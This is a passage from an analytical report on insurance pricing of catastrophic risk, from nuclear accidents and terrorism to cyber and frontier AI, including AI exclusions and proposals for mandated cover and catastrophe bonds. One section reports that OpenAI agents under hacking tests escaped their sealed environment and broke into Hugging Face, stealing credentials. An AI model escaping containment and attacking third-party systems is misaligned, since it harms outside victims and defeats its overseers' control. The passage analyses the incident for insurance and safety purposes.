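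Taylor reports that no incident in the 1980s was as serious as the worst of the 1970s. With at least 70 reactors operating, the insurers' rate of 1 in 400 per reactor per year would have produced nearly two major accidents in the decade on average. At that rate, the chance of none was about 17%, so the insurers' figure was probably too high for the 1980s, but it could have been right. It could also have been right in 1979 and too high later, since utilities had improved their equipment and training.

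### Were reactor owners overcharged?

By the late 1980s, the premiums were harder to defend as estimates of risk. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) used the premiums to calculate the implied chance of an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the legal term for an accident that releases a lot of radiation and causes substantial harm outside the plant. The average premium was about $800,000. They assumed that 60% of it went to administration and that such an accident would cost the insurers $35 million. This gave a chance of 0.9% a year, or about 1 in 110.

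That was thirty times the NRC's latest estimate of 0.03%, which again was for a core meltdown. The *Reactor Safety Study* had found that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant. If that was right, the gap between insurers and the regulator was more than thirtyfold.

With about 100 American reactors, a 0.9% annual chance per reactor would mean almost one such accident a year on average. If that had been the true rate, the chance of going five years without one would have been about 1%. Dubin and Rothwell concluded that the insurance was extremely expensive to administer, that insurers thought the risk was much higher than the NRC did, or both.

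The liability pool held part of each premium for ten years and then refunded whatever it had not needed for claims. It had paid refunds every year since 1967, and in 1983 it returned 37% of the premiums from 1973.

Even a fair price for covering a rare disaster should lead to regular refunds, because most decades don't include one. But the decade from 1973 to 1983 included Three Mile Island, and the pool still returned more than a third of the premiums. This is reasonable evidence that the 1973 liability premiums were too high for the claims that followed, even though the slice-by-slice calculation makes them look too low for an accident of that size.

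But the refunds can't explain the thirtyfold gap. Owners waited ten years for their money, and Chernick and colleagues put the average return on safe three-year investments at 7.6% a year from 1970 to early 1981. At that rate, a 37% refund was worth about 18% of the premium at the time the owner paid, so even if owners had counted on the refund, it would have lowered the effective price by less than a fifth.

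Insurance on the reactors themselves had a very different history. McClure, in *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance*, reports that by the end of 1971 insurers had collected about $47 million in premiums and had nearly $15 million in losses. The largest claim was about $3.5 million. Despite this substantial profit, insurers resisted lowering their rates because a single accident could cost them $100 million.

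A committee of five actuaries had to decide how much of the premium to set aside for such an accident. Records of large fires suggested setting aside less than half of the money meant for losses, but engineers and underwriters thought that radioactive contamination made a catastrophe much more likely. The committee used its judgement and chose half. It also estimated that a complete meltdown would cost insurers about $30 million if no radioactivity escaped from the reactor vessel.

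The committee's formula lowered rates by 7.7% in 1972. If no catastrophe happened, the discount would grow to more than 30% by 1979. The Three Mile Island accident happened that year and cost the property insurers $300 million, their policy's limit. Their premiums since the 1950s had totalled $242 million.

In 1971, nuclear property insurance looked overpriced, but by the end of 1979 one claim had exceeded all the premiums ever collected for it, not counting investment income. Liability insurers were still paying refunds. The accident behind the claim destroyed a reactor but did little damage outside the plant, so it made property insurance look underpriced and liability insurance look overpriced.

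Insurers may have been better at comparing reactors than at estimating the overall risk. Their engineers inspected each site, and a site's safety record could lower its liability premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. Trout cites research showing that the insurers' ratings agreed with the NRC's reports and with a private industry safety index. An insurer could therefore have known which reactors were more dangerous without knowing whether the average reactor would have a major accident once in 400 years or once in 4,000.

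### Terrorism before and after 2001

American insurers kept including terrorism cover in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks in the United States and elsewhere had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Trout, those attacks had little effect on insurers. The attacks of September 11, 2001, caused about $80 billion in total damage and cost insurers $32.5 billion, more than any previous event.

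Insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. The premium for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold relative to the amount of cover. The danger to an American airport can't have grown that much in a few months, so at least one of the two prices was a very poor estimate of the risk. The old price was clearly too low, since it included nothing for terrorism. The new price may have been too high, but insurers had also just lost much of their capital, and they would have charged more to risk the rest even if they had known the exact probability of another attack.

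Trout and colleagues write that the shortage of cover froze construction and grounded aviation. In 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required certain insurers to offer terrorism cover and committed the government to paying most of the losses from an extreme attack. Premiums since then have therefore reflected only part of the risk.

Insurers now study terrorism much more carefully. Carpenter and colleagues describe an annual exercise in which the US Treasury invents an attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane loaded with fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware attacks a large cloud provider. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants caused more than $240 billion in losses.

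These scenarios have insurers estimate what an attack would cost, but not how likely it is, because the Treasury specifies that the attack happens. Insurers need both estimates to set a premium. Commercial firms now sell terrorism models, and according to Trout, underwriters have told researchers that the models are very uncertain but better than nothing.

Carpenter and colleagues point out that many people considered terrorism uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and that a thriving market now exists. This shows that insurers can sell the cover with government support, but not that they have estimated the risk correctly. If an attack on the scale of September 11 happened once every 20 years on average, there would still be a 28% chance of going 25 years without one, so the lack of a major claim since 2001 is only modest evidence that insurers are charging enough.

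### Dedicated cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have had far more claims to learn from. To show that they price the risk well, Trout cites, among other evidence, results from the specialist insurers that sell the largest and most complex policies. From 2015 to 2017, only about 5% of these insurers had loss ratios above 100%. Even the worst ratios rarely exceeded 130%, and the insurers usually recovered within a year or two.

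The industry's low overall loss ratio in 2017 is weaker evidence of accurate pricing, because Trout treats a ratio below 40% as a possible sign of overpricing.

Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 during a surge in cyberattacks, many of which used ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Insurers quickly raised premiums. Trout attributes the losses mainly to the pandemic, when employees moved to remote work before their companies could secure it and criminals exploited people's fear and dependence on official announcements. Loss ratios and premiums have since returned to about their earlier levels.

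Trout therefore counts these losses as a failure to foresee the pandemic rather than a failure to price cyber risk. This is too generous to the insurers, who had agreed to pay for cyberattacks regardless of why they became more common. If every bad year can be excused by an outside cause, no amount of claims could show that cyber insurers had charged too little.

A better argument in their favour is that they corrected the error within about two years. Asbestos insurers remained liable under decades of old policies, but cyber insurers could change their prices and security requirements as policies came up for renewal. There is good evidence that this works for ordinary attacks, which produce many claims every year.

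None of these events cost cyber insurers enough to test how they had priced a catastrophe. Dedicated cyber policies bore only about a tenth of the NotPetya losses, and the CrowdStrike failure cost insurers at most $1.5 billion. By comparison, in one 2023 model, a one-in-250-year event would cause $30 billion of insured losses in the United States alone.

Suppose cyber insurers collect $6 billion a year in premiums, and a single attack could cost them $30 billion. If the chance of that attack in any year is 1 in 250, they should charge $120 million a year for it, or 2% of their premiums. If the chance is 1 in 50, they should charge $600 million, or 10%. In a year without the attack, their claims are the same in both cases.

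Cyber insurers may also be profitable because of what they don't cover. Trout acknowledges that their policies contain extensive exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. A good loss ratio on such a policy is evidence about the losses it covers, which may not include the worst ones.

### Does profit show that the price was right?

Trout argues from case studies of cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism that insurers are competent at pricing the risks they recognise. Trout attributes their failures with other risks to the limits of what anyone could have known, since governments, markets and other businesses were also unprepared for September 11.

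The case studies are good evidence that insurers usually avoid ruinously low prices when they know about a risk. They are weaker evidence that those prices are accurate, because Trout mostly judges insurers by their losses and profits, and an insurer that charges ten times the expected loss will do well by both measures. Competition would normally force such a price down, but nuclear liability insurers worked together in pools, and reactor owners had to buy the cover.

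Limits and exclusions also help an insurer survive a bad estimate. According to Trout, nuclear insurers have not substantially increased their maximum liability cover since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. If they had misjudged the chance of a $100 billion accident, the error would hardly show in their results, because they would pay only a small part of the cost.

Deliberate prices were still much more useful than the zero charge for malware or terrorism in ordinary policies. Anyone who compared Denenberg's figures with the official optimism about reactors in 1973 would have had good reason to ask which assumptions were wrong. But the premiums could not have settled the question, because they implied anything from one serious accident in 110 reactor-years to one in 1,700, depending on the year and the method. The definition of a serious accident also changed.

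Nuclear insurers also gained experience faster than insurers of other catastrophes may be able to. With 100 reactors operating separately, they gained 100 reactor-years of experience every year, whereas an insurer worried about a single worldwide cyberattack gains only one year of experience in that time.

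## How are insurers pricing and excluding AI risk now?

Nuclear insurers set their first premiums with almost no accidents to learn from, but they knew which reactors they were covering. Insurers today often don't know which customers use AI or what they use it for. In late 2026, most AI losses that insurers might have to pay for fell under policies that did not mention AI. Many insurers had prepared exclusions for AI, and a few sold policies written for AI failures.

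### Which ordinary policies might pay

Businesses can claim for many AI failures under ordinary policies, because those policies cover kinds of harm without specifying the technology. The table gives examples, most of them based on *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, an article by the American law firm Fenwick.

| Type of policy | An AI loss that might fall under it |
|---|---|
| General liability | A design error made with an AI tool injures someone |
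| Professional liability | A technology company's AI product gives customers wrong answers |
| Cyber | Employees paste confidential customer data into a chatbot |
| Directors' and officers' | Shareholders allege that a company exaggerated what its AI could do |
| Employment practices | Hiring software discriminates against some applicants |

Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) adds that a cyber or property policy might pay if an AI failure at a logistics platform disrupted a supply chain.

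Fenwick points out that which policy pays usually depends on the legal claim, not the technology. One event can also fall under several policies. According to Leung and colleagues, if criminals use a fake video of an executive to trick an employee into sending them money, a specialised policy may pay for the investigation, but coverage for the stolen money depends on the wording of the company's crime insurance.

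In February 2026, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote that general liability insurers do not currently model or price AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes this assessment and cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. The estimate comes from a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover. The exact figure deserves little weight, because insurers collect hardly any data on how their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the market in 2025 and warned that most of their answers reflected opinion rather than data.

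Those opinions may be too optimistic. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different people and asked different questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

### Comparing 55 threats with 26 products

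Leung and colleagues made the most detailed public map of this market. They listed 55 ways AI can cause a loss, such as hallucination (confidently producing false information), stolen data and rogue agents, and compared each with 26 insurance products. Fourteen of the products were policies or extensions that cover AI, six were existing types of insurance, and six were exclusions.

Three people independently decided whether each product covered each threat, excluded it or left it unclear, or whether there was no public position. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious answer if they could not agree. Of the 1,430 combinations of product and threat, 969 had no public position. Among the other 461, 53% were covered, 28% were unclear and 20% were excluded.

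The 53% is not the share of AI risk that insurers cover. The study included more than half of its products because they cover AI, and it treats all standard cyber insurance as one product, with the same weight as a start-up's new policy. The researchers also relied mostly on public descriptions rather than signed contracts. They counted hallucination as covered if a product page named it, so they describe their result as an upper limit.

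They also counted exclusions cautiously, treating the standard American ones as removing only three of the 55 threats from coverage, although a literal reading could remove many more. A broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley removed 39.

A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Drift rarely makes the news, so some cases probably went unrecorded. Insurers may also prefer to cover drift because they can measure a model's accuracy and base a contract on the result.

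CSIS reproduces a more pessimistic comparison by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank. The Association checked 14 AI risks against eight main types of corporate insurance and found at least limited cover in only 22 of the 112 combinations. It labelled the other 90 "excluded", but many of these gaps probably aren't specific to AI. General liability insurance, for example, was never meant to cover patent infringement.

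### What the new exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), the Verisk unit behind the 2006 virus exclusion, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for defective products and completed work, Verisk told Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

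Some insurers have gone further. Berkley's exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary policies applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". The wording, reprinted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, covers AI use by any person or entity, so a company could lose cover because one of its suppliers used AI.

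Insurers generally have to file new policy wording with state regulators before using it. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

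The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors. It found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 (58%) were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the records came from every state except Minnesota and that monthly filings peaked in February.

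These are records of forms rather than policies, so an insurer that files one exclusion in 40 states can create 40 records without adding it to any policy. AIG, for example, got permission to exclude generative AI but has said it has no current plans to do so, according to CSIS. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. The count also leaves out insurers that don't have to file their forms with the states, so the number of policies with an exclusion could be much higher or lower than the records suggest.

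Competition may slow the adoption of AI exclusions, as it did with silent cyber coverage. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who advises on these exclusions, told Jergler that insurers might hesitate because broad exclusions would make their policies less attractive. Brokers are already objecting. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

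### How far does "arising out of" reach?

The ISO forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. Neither of those terms has an obvious limit.

Suppose an engineer uses a chatbot for one calculation in a large building project. The calculation is wrong, a colleague approves it, and part of the building later collapses. The exclusion could remove cover for all $5 million of the damage, even though AI did perhaps 1% of the work. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* gives a similar example involving a drawing, and warns that an insurer might refuse to pay even though people had reviewed it. Rosanes reports the same concern about contractors who use AI only to prepare an estimate.

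The definition of generative AI is also broad, covering any machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes a camera system that wrongly approves a whole run of defective products. An insurer could argue that "pass" is a response, although most people would not call the system generative AI. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filling Trends for 2026* also reports a concern that the definitions do not distinguish between a company's own AI tools and services it buys from others.

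Some exclusions can apply without proof that AI caused the loss. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes one that applies to any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use of generative AI. CSIS notes that under Berkley's wording, a plaintiff's allegation of AI use might be enough to remove cover, even if it turned out to be false. Plaintiffs may therefore leave AI out of their complaints, because they usually want the defendant's insurer to pay.

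Courts may read the AI exclusions more narrowly than insurers hope, as New Jersey's courts did with the war exclusion in Merck's policies. But insurers have a much better argument with the new exclusions because these name AI, while Merck's insurers were relying on old wording about war.

When an insurer adds an AI exclusion to a general liability policy, it removes cover that it had been providing at no extra charge. The premium contains no estimate of AI risk either before or after the change.

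### Cover that names AI

In October 2026, Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported that some British insurers were adding language to their main commercial policies to confirm that AI losses were covered, while American insurers remained focused on exclusions. The London insurer CFC had added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June. British insurers had been through a similar process with cyber losses, when Lloyd's required them to include or exclude the risk in every policy. But insurers can confirm AI cover without charging for it, in which case the policy is clearer but its price still doesn't account for the AI risk.

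Several American companies do sell AI cover, so the difference between the two countries is also not absolute. The table lists some of the main products worldwide, with the maximum payment per customer where CSIS reports it.

| Seller | What the cover names | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model performing below an agreed standard | – |
| Armilla | Hallucinations, poor performance, regulatory violations | $25 million |
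| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Agents' hallucinations, copyright infringement, data leaks | $50 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | – |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | – |
| Coalition | The cost of responding to deepfakes | – |

Munich Re has sold its product since 2018, but most of the others appeared in 2025 or 2026. In November 2026, Cowbell announced a separate policy for small and medium-sized American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

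Munich Re's approach is the closest to ordinary insurance pricing. The insurer and the customer agree on an accuracy or error rate, and the insurer pays if the model does worse. Munich Re can test the model first, as it did with a tool for screening mortgages. If the tests suggest a 2% yearly chance that the model will miss its target, and a miss would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. This is a real estimate of risk, but only for one tool doing one job.

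AXA XL's cover applies to companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models, but not to those that use outside services such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an insurer can inspect a model its customer controls much more easily than one the customer gets from an outside provider.

Many of the sellers, including Armilla, AIUC and Testudo, are agencies that design and sell policies for insurers. Such agencies usually earn commissions while the insurers bear most of the losses, so an agency that needs to grow may be tempted to charge too little. AIUC requires an audit against its own safety standard, which should help it avoid the riskiest customers but may not remove that temptation.

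### What does AI cover cost?

Leung and colleagues list the products' sellers, launch dates and several limits, but no prices. Trout says cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of a policy's limit. At those rates, an AI policy with a $50 million limit would cost $25,000 to $250,000 a year. There is no public evidence that AI insurers charge premiums close to this range.

The best available figures are for what customers might pay. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. More than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The survey doesn't show whether a 10% increase would cover the expected losses.

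Insurers have very little claims experience to use in pricing AI risk. Armilla and AIUC had been selling their policies for less than two years when Leung and colleagues wrote, and no insurer had published a record of how its AI claims had developed. Losses also vary enormously. In CSIS's examples, they range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed after its chatbot gave a customer false information to the $1.5 billion the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay authors to settle a copyright case. The average loss therefore depends almost entirely on how often the largest losses happen.

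Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely less on past claims and more on tests of AI systems' performance. They report that the length of the tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so claims data would soon be out of date. But insurers can't always run the tests. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". If so, a high AI premium may consist mostly of loading.

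### How AI developers insure themselves

The policies described so far are mainly for businesses that use AI. The companies that build the most capable models need far more cover, and much less is known about what they have.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, though Semafor's summary of the report said the amount was disputed. Anthropic was paying part of its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds, and a $300 million policy would have paid for only a fifth of the settlement.

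Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide AI models. CSIS contrasts this with established types of insurance, such as property, where a single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some cyber and other risks. A captive's premium is poor evidence of risk because the parent company pays it to its own subsidiary and bears the loss even if the premium is too low. An outside reinsurer that took on part of the risk would have a reason to price it accurately, but that price would probably be private.

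Developers also limit what they owe through contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a business pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and a model error costs it $10 million, it could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI, leaving the business or its own insurer to cover the other $9.8 million. OpenAI and several other providers protect customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims for injury, discrimination or defamation.

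The premium for a developer's liability insurance would therefore leave out much of the damage its models cause. The insurers of thousands of its customers may have to pay for that damage instead.

### Many customers, few models

More than 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer can spread its business across hospitals, banks and retailers and still have most of them relying on the same few models.

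Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for up to $5 million each, and each of the three providers supplies 270 of them. A serious defect in one provider's model could cost the insurer up to $1.35 billion. If only a tenth of those 270 businesses made a claim, and the average claim was $1 million, the insurer would owe $27 million. The range is wide because nobody has seen a model failure cause insured losses on that scale.

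AI insurers rarely ask which model each customer uses. They would need to know this to add up their exposure, as property insurers could have done for malware.

CSIS argues that AI is more dangerous in this respect than cyber risk, because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure suggest this understates the cyber risk. AI losses may also vary more between companies, since a model that gets worse at judging job applications would harm an employer that uses it for hiring but not one that uses it to write code. A complete outage would affect both, although some companies could switch to another provider.

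Kalinich has said that insurers can't afford a provider's mistake that produces 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers a failure spread across many insurers' customers. They doubt that businesses would pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case, and expect insurers to lower limits or add exclusions for such failures. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by the failure of an outside model provider until they can manage the risk. If insurers take that advice, even policies that explicitly cover AI will exclude the most correlated AI losses.

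### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability escaped a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They stole credentials and moved through its systems for nearly four days but did not touch customer data, according to CSIS.

The break-in raised questions about who would pay for a more destructive attack. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so OpenAI's usual cap on liability would not have applied, but Hugging Face would have had to prove its case in court. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI's insurers might refuse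 to pay any penalties, which liability policies often exclude.

A company's cyber and professional policies may not cover damage caused by its own rogue AI agent if they define a "user" as an employee or contractor. CSIS describes a review of the incident, written with input from about 700 heads of corporate security, which recommended that companies check this definition.

Verisk confirmed ISO's plan to exclude AI agents on July 10, eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged its role in the break-in. The break-in therefore can't have prompted the plan, though CSIS treats the plan as evidence of the market's reaction. ISO was already worried about agents, and the break-in probably made its new exclusions easier for insurers to justify.

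### AI-assisted attacks in the autumn

The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks that autumn was a more immediate problem for insurers. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in these attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind.

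Cyber insurance would usually pay for these losses. Fenwick notes that many insurers treat AI as an extension of ordinary cyber risks, and some have confirmed that they cover attacks carried out with it. But their premiums may be too low, because they set them when attacks cost more to run. CSIS quotes William Altman of CyberCube, who pointed out that ransomware used to require a team, whose pay limited the number of attacks worth attempting. If AI makes attacks 50% more common while premiums and the average claim stay the same, a 50% loss ratio will rise to 75%.

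Cyber insurers can raise prices at renewal, as they did after the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021. But most annual policies in force in September had not come up for renewal by early December, so much of any increase would not appear until 2027.

### Is there a premium for an AI catastrophe?

There is no public premium for catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The policies with known limits pay at most $50 million, and they cover named failures such as hallucinations and data leaks. OpenAI's reported cover is larger, but its price is not public. Nobody has issued an AI catastrophe bond, partly because investors and insurers have not agreed on what event would trigger a payment.

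Trout and colleagues think ordinary AI cover could reach billions of dollars by 2030, but they do not expect conventional insurance to cover the worst cases, such as AI-assisted biological attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure and the loss of human control over AI systems. They suggest that developers might insure one another through a mutual, with governments paying for losses too large for private insurers.

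Even if OpenAI published its premium, the figure would be hard to use as an estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose OpenAI paid $9 million a year for the $300 million of cover. Copyright cases and lawsuits over individual deaths might account for nearly all of that premium, and the price would not reflect any losses above the limit.

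## How much can an early premium tell us about catastrophic risk from frontier AI?

No insurer publishes a price for an AI catastrophe, but several writers have proposed ways to create one. They hope insurers would estimate the risk more carefully than other people do. An expert who told a survey that the yearly chance of a disaster was 1%, when it was really 10%, would lose no money, but an insurer that made the same mistake on a $2 billion policy would undercharge by $180 million a year, before loading.

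Insurers are also more independent than AI developers. Trout argues that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the danger, much as the insurer with the lowest estimate tends to win the customer.

Most policies last a year, so an insurer would have to reconsider its price at each renewal in light of new models, incidents and court rulings. A series of annual prices could show whether insurers were becoming more worried.

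### Compulsory cover

Trout proposes that governments require the few frontier AI companies to carry insurance against specific catastrophes, for at least about $2 billion each. The policies could not exclude the collapse of critical infrastructure, attacks with biological or other weapons of mass destruction, or failures that spread among AI agents. A developer could not use its own captive insurer, and the insurer would need a high credit rating.

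Few insurers would volunteer to sell this cover, but from conversations with insurers, Trout expects that some would sell a few hundred million dollars of it for 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market would probably fail much above $500 million. Those percentages are the closest we have to a public price for catastrophic AI risk. If expenses take 20% of the premium and the insurer wants the rest to be two to eight times the expected loss, they imply a 0.6% to 4% chance of a full loss each year. But they are informal guesses about what insurers might quote, and nobody is known to have bought cover at those prices.

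To reach $2 billion, Trout wants developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. If they did not, the government could make insurers sell the cover through a joint pool at a higher price. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members, so it would understand the technology better than the pool. But its members would all benefit from low premiums and from the impression that AI is safe. Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that no single developer would control the mutual's board. That would stop one company from setting its own premium, but not all of them from agreeing on a low one.

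A mutual insurer can also charge low premiums at first and demand more from its members after a disaster. Its early premiums would then be as hard to interpret as those of the nuclear pool that could do the same.

A looser mandate would produce a much less useful price. Trout warns that if governments required only about $100 million of general AI cover and allowed exclusions, insurers would compete for customers and wait for claims before studying the risk closely. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for the worst events. The private premium might then leave out most of the catastrophic risk, because the government would bear it.

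### Catastrophe bonds

Reti and Weil propose raising the money from investors instead. A separate company would sell them catastrophe bonds and hold their money as collateral, and the AI developer would pay them an annual coupon.

They suggest a coupon of 10% to 14% of the collateral, which assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and investors who want five to seven times that. Because the coupon is calculated from the 2%, it isn't evidence for it. If investors accepted a 12% coupon, the implied expected loss would be 2.4% at a multiple of five and 1.7% at seven. At 2.29, the multiple Artemis reported for existing catastrophe bonds, it would be 5.2%.

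The bond's trigger would determine what the coupon measured. If the bond paid only after a court awarded damages, the price would include investors' doubts about the lawsuit. Reti and Weil also consider measurable events, such as an AI system independently gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. Such a trigger would avoid the courts, but a catastrophe might not involve the chosen event.

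Another option is to pay out when total AI losses across the industry pass a threshold. Reti and Weil worry that this would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, because all developers would share the cost. But it may be the most informative option, because nobody would have to prove which company was responsible, and the price would reflect the risk of accidents at any developer.

Investors would probably want a larger loading on an AI catastrophe bond than on a hurricane bond. An AI catastrophe could crash technology stocks, so they would lose money on the bond just as their other investments fell. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, though that would also cost money. An outsider could not work out the extra charge from hurricane bonds, because their losses have little to do with the stock market.

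Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds would reveal much by themselves, because investors know far less about the models than developers do, and someone would still have to do a costly risk assessment. If most investors relied on the same assessment, the coupon would largely reflect that assessment. The first bonds would also be small. Reti and Weil imagine five developers each paying about $10 million a year, which would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral in total. Reti has a commercial interest in the idea because, according to AI Frontiers' profile *Daniel Reti*, he runs a start-up that measures AI risk.

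### From a premium to a probability

If one of these proposals succeeds and a developer's premium becomes public, anyone who treats that premium as an estimate of catastrophic risk must make six assumptions, each of which has failed in an earlier case.

| Assumption | Where it failed | Likely error in the estimated chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer knows which events the policy covers | Property insurers owed for malware and national lockdowns they had not priced | Too low |
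| Courts will hold the policyholder liable | Few asbestos workers won lawsuits against manufacturers before the 1970s | Too low |
| The insurer can pay | Lloyd's of London nearly collapsed in the 1990s | Too low |
| The loss fits under the limit | Nuclear insurers covered only the first part of the damage from a large accident | Too high for the worst disasters, because smaller ones also use up the limit |
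| Outsiders know the loading | O'Hare Airport's premium rose more than 275-fold relative to its cover after September 11 | Too high if the insurer charges more for uncertainty than outsiders assume |
| The risk stays the same until the policy ends | Ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021 | Too low if the risk is growing |

Trout's mandate would help most with the first assumption. By naming the catastrophes, it would force insurers to consider them, so insurers would not leave them out of the price by oversight, as they did with malware. Insurers could still disagree with a court about what counted as, say, a failure of critical infrastructure.

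A low premium could mean that insurers expect few disasters, or that they expect few successful lawsuits. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that owes nothing for a disaster has little to insure. But liability can be hard to establish. If a terrorist used an AI model to help make a pathogen, the victims might have to prove that the developer had been careless and that the model had made a difference. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI.

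The law could also change, as it did for asbestos. Software companies disclaim liability in their contracts. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products, but those for software still stand. Trout would remove much of this uncertainty by making developers alone liable for the named catastrophes, even when they had not been careless. The premium would then depend more on the technology and less on the courts.

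An insurer's finances affect its prices because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion in capital sells a single $2 billion policy. A full loss would cost its owners only $1 billion, so they might charge half as much as a stronger insurer would. An outsider who estimated the probability of a full loss by dividing the expected loss implied by the premium by the $2 billion limit would then get half the right figure. A mutual of AI developers might have a similar problem, since a catastrophe at one member could ruin the others just when they had to pay. Catastrophe bonds avoid this problem because the collateral is set aside in advance.

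An article in Lawfare proposes that when a frontier AI developer causes more damage than it can pay for, other frontier developers should share the cost. Each developer's premium would then have to cover accidents at other developers as well as its own. This would make the premium a better guide to the whole industry's risk but a worse one to that developer's.

An insurer owes nothing above the policy limit, even if it could afford to pay more. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. If courts awarded $1 million for each death, the damages would be $1 trillion, or 500 times a $2 billion limit.

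The loading rises and falls with the insurance market, and a government promise to cover the largest losses would lower premiums without making AI safer.

The risk could also change a lot during a one-year policy. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold in that time. Nobody knows how closely danger follows capability. But if the yearly rate of catastrophes began at 1% and also doubled every four months, it would average about 3.4% over the policy and reach 8% by the end. An insurer that considered only the models available on the first day would then charge less than a third of what it needed.

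### A worked example

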